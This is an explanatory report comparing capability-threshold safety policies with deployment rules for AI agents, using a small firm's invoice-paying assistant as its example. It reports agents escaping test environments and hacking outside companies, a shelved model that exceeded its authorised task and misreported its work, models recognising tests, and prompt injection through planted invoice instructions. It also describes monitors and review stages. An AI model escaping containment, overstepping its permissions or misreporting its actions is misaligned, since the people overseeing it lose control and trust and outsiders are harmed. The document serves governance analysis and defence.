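| Flaws that attackers had used before defenders found them | A rising share of all serious flaws | A falling share |
| Money lost and days of disruption, by size of organisation | Losses rise faster than online business | Losses fall, including at small firms |
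| Cost to an attacker of each successful break-in | It falls | It rises, because more attempts fail |

The figures by size of organisation matter because an average could hide a shift in risk. Large companies might become much harder to attack while criminals move on to smaller firms like Dana's, and total losses could stay the same. Insurers hold some of the necessary records, since they pay for the damage whether or not anyone finds that an agent caused it.

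AISI could use its ranges to run a controlled test. It would run the same network four ways, with an agent helping the attackers, the defenders, both or neither, and with skilled people on both sides each time. Break-ins would predictably rise when only the attackers have an agent, so the informative comparison is between the runs where both sides have one and the runs where neither does. If there are fewer break-ins when both sides have one, agents favour defenders in that setting. Repeating the test with each new model would show whether the advantage grows or shrinks as agents improve.

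Such a test would also have to count the unintended damage defenders cause. An agent that stops every intruder by disconnecting the company from the internet hasn't usefully defended it. The institute could then weaken the defence to match ordinary conditions, with a security team that works only office hours and software updates that are installed only at the end of the month.

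## Should safeguards follow what a model can do or what an agent may touch?

Developers and regulators have to choose safeguards now, before anyone has measured whether better agents help attackers or defenders more. Under a threshold policy, testers check whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. For example, they may test whether the model could help somebody make a chemical weapon. Deployment rules apply to a particular agent with its tools, data and users, such as a limit on how much Dana's assistant may pay without asking her.

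### Thresholds for the model

According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, developers' threshold policies commonly set out when to test a model, call for tests that bring out its full abilities, and include conditions for halting development if a dangerous ability appears before the safeguards are ready.

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company originally listed the safeguards required at each level of ability and committed to pause if it couldn't put them in place in time. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and version 3.4, which took effect in July, was still listed as the latest on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would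 set the pace. The company therefore separates what it plans to do regardless from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it no longer promises to meet the industry standard alone.

The policy has four thresholds:

- **Known types of chemical or biological weapon.** The model significantly helps people with a basic technical education to make and use them.
- **New types of chemical or biological weapon.** The model can replace one of the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.
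- **Sabotage in high-stakes settings.** People rely heavily on the system, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it can act independently and deceptively enough to make sabotage plausible.
- **Automated research.** The model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or automation doubles the pace of AI progress.

For future models, Anthropic no longer attaches a fixed list of safeguards to each threshold because it found such lists too rigid. It now asks for a strong argument that the risk is low. This lets the company adapt, but outsiders can check a list much more easily than an argument. Anthropic publishes its reasoning in a risk report every three to six months, and separately analyses any newly released model that is significantly more capable than those it has already assessed.

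None of the thresholds covers payments, email or hacking, even though Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. The sabotage threshold depends on access as well as capability, since a model with no access to sensitive assets couldn't cross it.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, defines two levels of dangerous ability, "High" and "Critical", in biological and chemical weapons, hacking and AI that improves itself. OpenAI may not release a model that reaches "High" until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. An internal group recommends the safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject its advice.

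The EU AI Act sets a legal threshold that is easier to measure. The law presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The provider must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. Computing power is only a proxy for ability, and it becomes a worse one as developers learn to get more out of the same hardware. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets such laws. Unlike OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, this document depends on legal computing thresholds.

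### Rules for the deployment

OWASP, a nonprofit best known for its list of common weaknesses in websites, published its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* in December 2025. The first three risks are hijacking of an agent's goal, misuse of its tools and abuse of its identity or privileges. The others are malicious components from suppliers, unexpected code execution, poisoned memory, insecure messages between agents, failures that spread, misplaced human trust and agents that go rogue. The list is the same whether an agent runs on the newest model or an old one. OWASP also extends the principle of least privilege to "least agency", which means giving an agent no more autonomy than its task needs.

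NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) is broader. It recommends that organisations assign responsibility for AI, describe how they use it, and measure and manage the risks. It also recommends monitoring any pre-trained model they build on as part of routine maintenance. The framework is voluntary and predates most agents. In February 2026, NIST started its AI Agent Standards Initiative to encourage industry standards and open protocols for agents, and to support research on their security and identity.

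Under the agentic risk framework from GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, a team lists its agent's capabilities, looks up the risks that come with each and then chooses controls for those risks. GovTech uses "capability" to mean a kind of activity, such as making payments, whereas in Anthropic's and OpenAI's threshold policies it means how good a model is at something dangerous.

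GovTech's *Capability Risks*, in its 2025 version, links 15 capabilities to 45 risks. They fall into three groups: thinking (such as planning), interacting with people and services, and operating computer systems. For each risk, GovTech cites a paper or a real case. As evidence that an agent may make false promises to the public, for example, it cites a car dealer's chatbot that users talked into offering a new Chevrolet for $1. Two of the 15 capabilities matter most for an assistant that handles a firm's email and payments:

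| Capability | Risks GovTech lists | A control that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| Official communications | Inaccurate promises, undesirable content, malicious content, unclear authorship, leaked sensitive data | Dana approves messages to new recipients |
| Business transactions | Unauthorised payments; attackers obtaining payment credentials through the agent | A payment limit, with credentials kept where the model can't read them |

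The controls in the table are examples for Dana's firm, not GovTech's wording. They show how directly the method leads from a permission to a step a small business could take.

### One upgrade, six frameworks

Suppose Dana's assistant reads suppliers' emails and pays their invoices. The provider then replaces the underlying model with a more capable one, which it can do without telling her. The assistant's permissions stay the same.

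| Framework | What somebody should recheck | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Weapons, sabotage and automated research, if the model is significantly more capable | Whether the model pays a false invoice |
| OpenAI's framework | Whether the model has reached High or Critical | The same, and any change too small to cross a level |
| EU AI Act | The provider's assessment of systemic risks, and its documentation for companies that build on the model | Dana's settings and account limits |
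| OWASP's list | Nothing automatically; a new review would cover hijacking and misuse of tools | The upgrade itself, if nobody orders a review |
| NIST's framework | The new model, as part of routine monitoring | Firms that do no monitoring |
| GovTech's framework | Little, because the list of capabilities is unchanged | A change in how easily strangers can fool the model |

Dana's most urgent question is whether the new model is easier or harder to trick with a false invoice. A threshold policy could lead to tests of the upgraded model, but for other dangers. Deployment rules do cover this kind of trick, though they may not prompt anyone to check for it again after an upgrade. NIST's item on monitoring comes closest to filling this gap, but somebody at the company that sells the assistant would have to follow it. Dana also can't assume that a more capable model is safer, since some have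 been easier to hijack than weaker models in the same family.

If instead the model stays the same and Dana connects the payment service for the first time, neither developer's policy would require a new test, but GovTech's method would immediately add the two risks for business transactions.

European rules may partly close this gap. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI must revise its safety reports on models when further training changes their abilities or new integrations increase the risk. This requirement could apply if OpenAI connected a model to a payment network for all its users, but probably not if one printer made the connection on her own.

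### Scoring sixteen frameworks against 193 threats

In *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), Lazer, Aryal and colleagues argue that safety frameworks centred on models don't adequately cover the risks of whole agent systems, such as collusion between agents, false memories and cascading failures. In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026), Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty tried to measure such gaps in sixteen security and governance frameworks. They submitted the study to NIST in response to its request for information on agent security.

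The researchers began with an 86-chapter technical description of multi-agent systems, from which a generative AI model proposed about 1,700 possible threats. A certified specialist in AI agents reviewed these, and the researchers organised the result into 193 main threats in nine categories. They then scored every framework against each threat on a three-point scale.

One threat is that approval screens can hide what a person is approving. The person may see a single button marked "Schedule follow-up emails", but pressing it runs five tools, one of which searches a database of 50,000 customer records. When several agents pass work to one another, there may be no screen that shows the whole chain, so the person approves steps that nobody has described to them.

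| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Best overall | OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative, 65.3% |
| Best for the design phase | OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative |
| Best for development and operation | A toolkit from the US Defense Department's AI office |
| Weakest category | Unpredictable behaviour, average score 1.231 |
| Second weakest category | Data leakage, average score 1.340 |
| Threats that no framework covered | 5 |

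The researchers had expected an average score of at least 2. They also conclude that no framework covers the majority of any category, which seems to contradict OWASP's score of 65.3%. Both can be true if the scale runs from 1 to 3 and the percentage is a share of the maximum score. OWASP's average would then be 1.96, just below 2. A framework that ignored every threat would still score 33% on that scale, so 65.3% would overstate how much OWASP covers.

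The low score for unpredictable behaviour matters for upgrades. An agent may choose different steps for the same request even when nobody has changed the model, but many security reviews rely on software behaving the same way after it passes a test. Data leakage is a more surprising weakness because it is one of the oldest concerns in computer security.

The ranking has limits. An AI model proposed the threats, few people checked them, and Nguyen and colleagues kept only threats specific to multi-agent systems, which favours frameworks written for agents. The scores also measure only what a document mentions. Nobody has checked whether firms that follow OWASP's advice have fewer incidents than firms that don't.

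### OpenAI's two pauses and a shelved model

In 2026, OpenAI had to apply its threshold policy under pressure. On 18 August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for slowing down: its agents' intrusion at Hugging Face, and early evidence that its coming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for hacking. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning meant to prepare models for release and put its largest training run on hold. OpenAI also announced that it would rewrite the Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from December 2023.

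OpenAI's new monitoring system checks every token a model produces and aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity. It adds about 20% to the computing needed. OpenAI made the system mandatory for reinforcement learning on its most capable models. It had not been running on the model that broke into Hugging Face because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what that model could do.

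Rules of this kind also depend on the people who apply them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded in July the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating, the company's first. OpenAI had concluded that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI could still release Astra that month because the framework allows a release with strong enough safeguards.

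A second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, covered training and evaluation of the most capable models. It began after a research model gained limited internet access. During the pause, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company said the model "didn’t quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Astra was supposed to be much better at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). But OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said it had done worse than its predecessor on two tests, of staying within its authorised task and of reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

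OpenAI rejected the successor to GPT-6 Astra because of how the newer model behaved. A capability threshold or a deployment rule wouldn't explain the decision, because Astra was already on sale despite having reached the highest level for hacking, and its successor was to run in the same products, ChatGPT and Codex. Safeguards can therefore also depend on a model's tendencies, which can't be inferred from its abilities or permissions.

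On the day it confirmed the cancellation, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposed requiring developers to document why a frontier training run is safe before continuing it. A safety case is a structured argument from evidence, like those engineers prepare for aircraft and nuclear plants. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration for now.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* added review stages in November. A model needs one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release.

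| Stage | Main safeguards |
|---|---|
| Research | Sandboxes, training without live internet access, and a system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order |
| Use by staff | Alignment tests and close monitoring |
| Release | Protection against misuse and misaligned behaviour on a large scale |

These stages resemble deployment rules inside the laboratory, since a model gets more access only after a review. They also fill a gap in a policy that focuses on release by covering testing, which is when agents reached Hugging Face.

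Anthropic took a different step at the end of November and paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he still considers a halt to AI development neither feasible nor desirable. He wants laws that require risk assessments, outside audits and evaluators inside companies, and that limit the pace of development. A pause in releases protects the public from misuse of a new model but does not prevent accidents in a developer's own tests.

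### Does European law reach a laboratory test?

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, 2026). According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month, after both had disclosed that agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

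By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) adds that some lawyers think a research exemption excludes such tests from the law.

The Commission and the developers could each find support in the AI Act. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. The Commission could argue that a test became a real-world one when the agents broke into real companies. The developers could reply that the Act defines real-world testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, and that nobody intended these agents to attack outsiders.

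Article 55 may help the Commission more because it requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may come from a model's development as well as its sale and use. But that duty may not apply to a model that has never been on the market. OpenAI's research model was unreleased, whereas Anthropic's incidents involved some released models, so the duty could apply differently to the two companies. For Anthropic, its application may depend largely on whether each test took place before or after the model's release.

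If the exemption covers these tests, the law's strictest duties begin only after the stage when July's worst incidents happened. But if the law is read broadly, heavy duties could discourage testers, who have to provoke dangerous behaviour to find it.

### The case that thresholds arrive late

Critics of capability thresholds can point to the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI reserved its strongest monitoring for models it considered dangerous enough to need it, and it underestimated one model. Any safeguard that depends on a test result has this weakness, because the test may understate what the model can do.

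Developers have found the tests hard to run well. When Anthropic (2026) reviewed the first year of its policy, it reported that some tests had left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities. The policy had also called for a safety margin, so that testers would have warning well before a model reached a dangerous ability, but Anthropic could not confidently predict the size of that margin. By February 2026, the company found it increasingly difficult to rule out that a model had crossed its threshold for automated research, and the judgement had become more subjective than it would have liked. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, adds that abilities may change suddenly as models grow and that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

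Each delay is more serious because AI is progressing quickly. METR's latest figures suggest that the length of tasks AI can finish doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, it more than triples in six months, the longest interval between Anthropic's risk reports.

Defenders of thresholds have good replies to part of this criticism, but those replies make safeguards depend less on the tests. A developer can act on a suspicion, as OpenAI did in August when it slowed down before it had confirmed Astra's rating. Anthropic committed to writing a sabotage report for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, so that its safeguards would depend less on a disputed yes-or-no judgment. It also doesn't wait for the next scheduled report when it releases a much stronger model.

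### The case that people ignore deployment rules

A handful of companies train the most capable models, but millions of people and firms decide what agents may do. Advice from OWASP and NIST is voluntary for all of them. Dana has no security team, and she is unlikely to read a list of ten risks before connecting her bank account. Even programmers approve nearly every request that Claude Code makes.

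The July incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI showed that expert organisations have trouble with access rules too. All three knew far more about the danger than an ordinary business does.

A deployment rule can work even if nobody reads it. The company that sells Dana's assistant can set a low payment limit by default, and her bank can enforce its own. Governments could also turn advice into law. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI asks them to require developers, model hosts, companies that build products on models, and users to secure the systems they control. This would spread responsibility more widely, which is also in OpenAI's interest.

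Where the law doesn't require threshold policies, they are no less voluntary than guidelines that users can ignore, because developers can rewrite them. Anthropic had promised to pause regardless of what its competitors did, but it withdrew that promise. OpenAI's leaders can overrule their advisers.

### Who controls the permissions?

The better approach depends largely on who sets the agent's permissions. Dana wants protection from false invoices, so a limit on her agent's payments helps her. A criminal who uses an agent to break into her accounts will give it every permission it can use. Only safeguards in the model, or restrictions on who gets the model, can hinder the criminal before the attack reaches its target. Capability thresholds therefore make most sense for malicious use, provided criminals can't download the model.

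The two approaches can be combined to guard against hijacking and honest mistakes. Suppose the company behind Dana's assistant limits payments made without her approval to $500 a day. Before each model upgrade, it also tests the new model on 300 invoices that contain planted instructions. If the model follows none of them, the company can be 95% confident that attacks of that kind succeed less than 1% of the time. A cleverer attack might still succeed, but the payment limit would still apply. If Dana checks her account every Friday, a hijacked assistant can lose her at most $3,500 in a week.

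The same routine should run when Dana asks for a higher limit. None of the six frameworks requires both checks for a firm like hers. The assistant's maker is best placed to do both, because it hears about new models from the provider and can see which permissions its customers have turned on.
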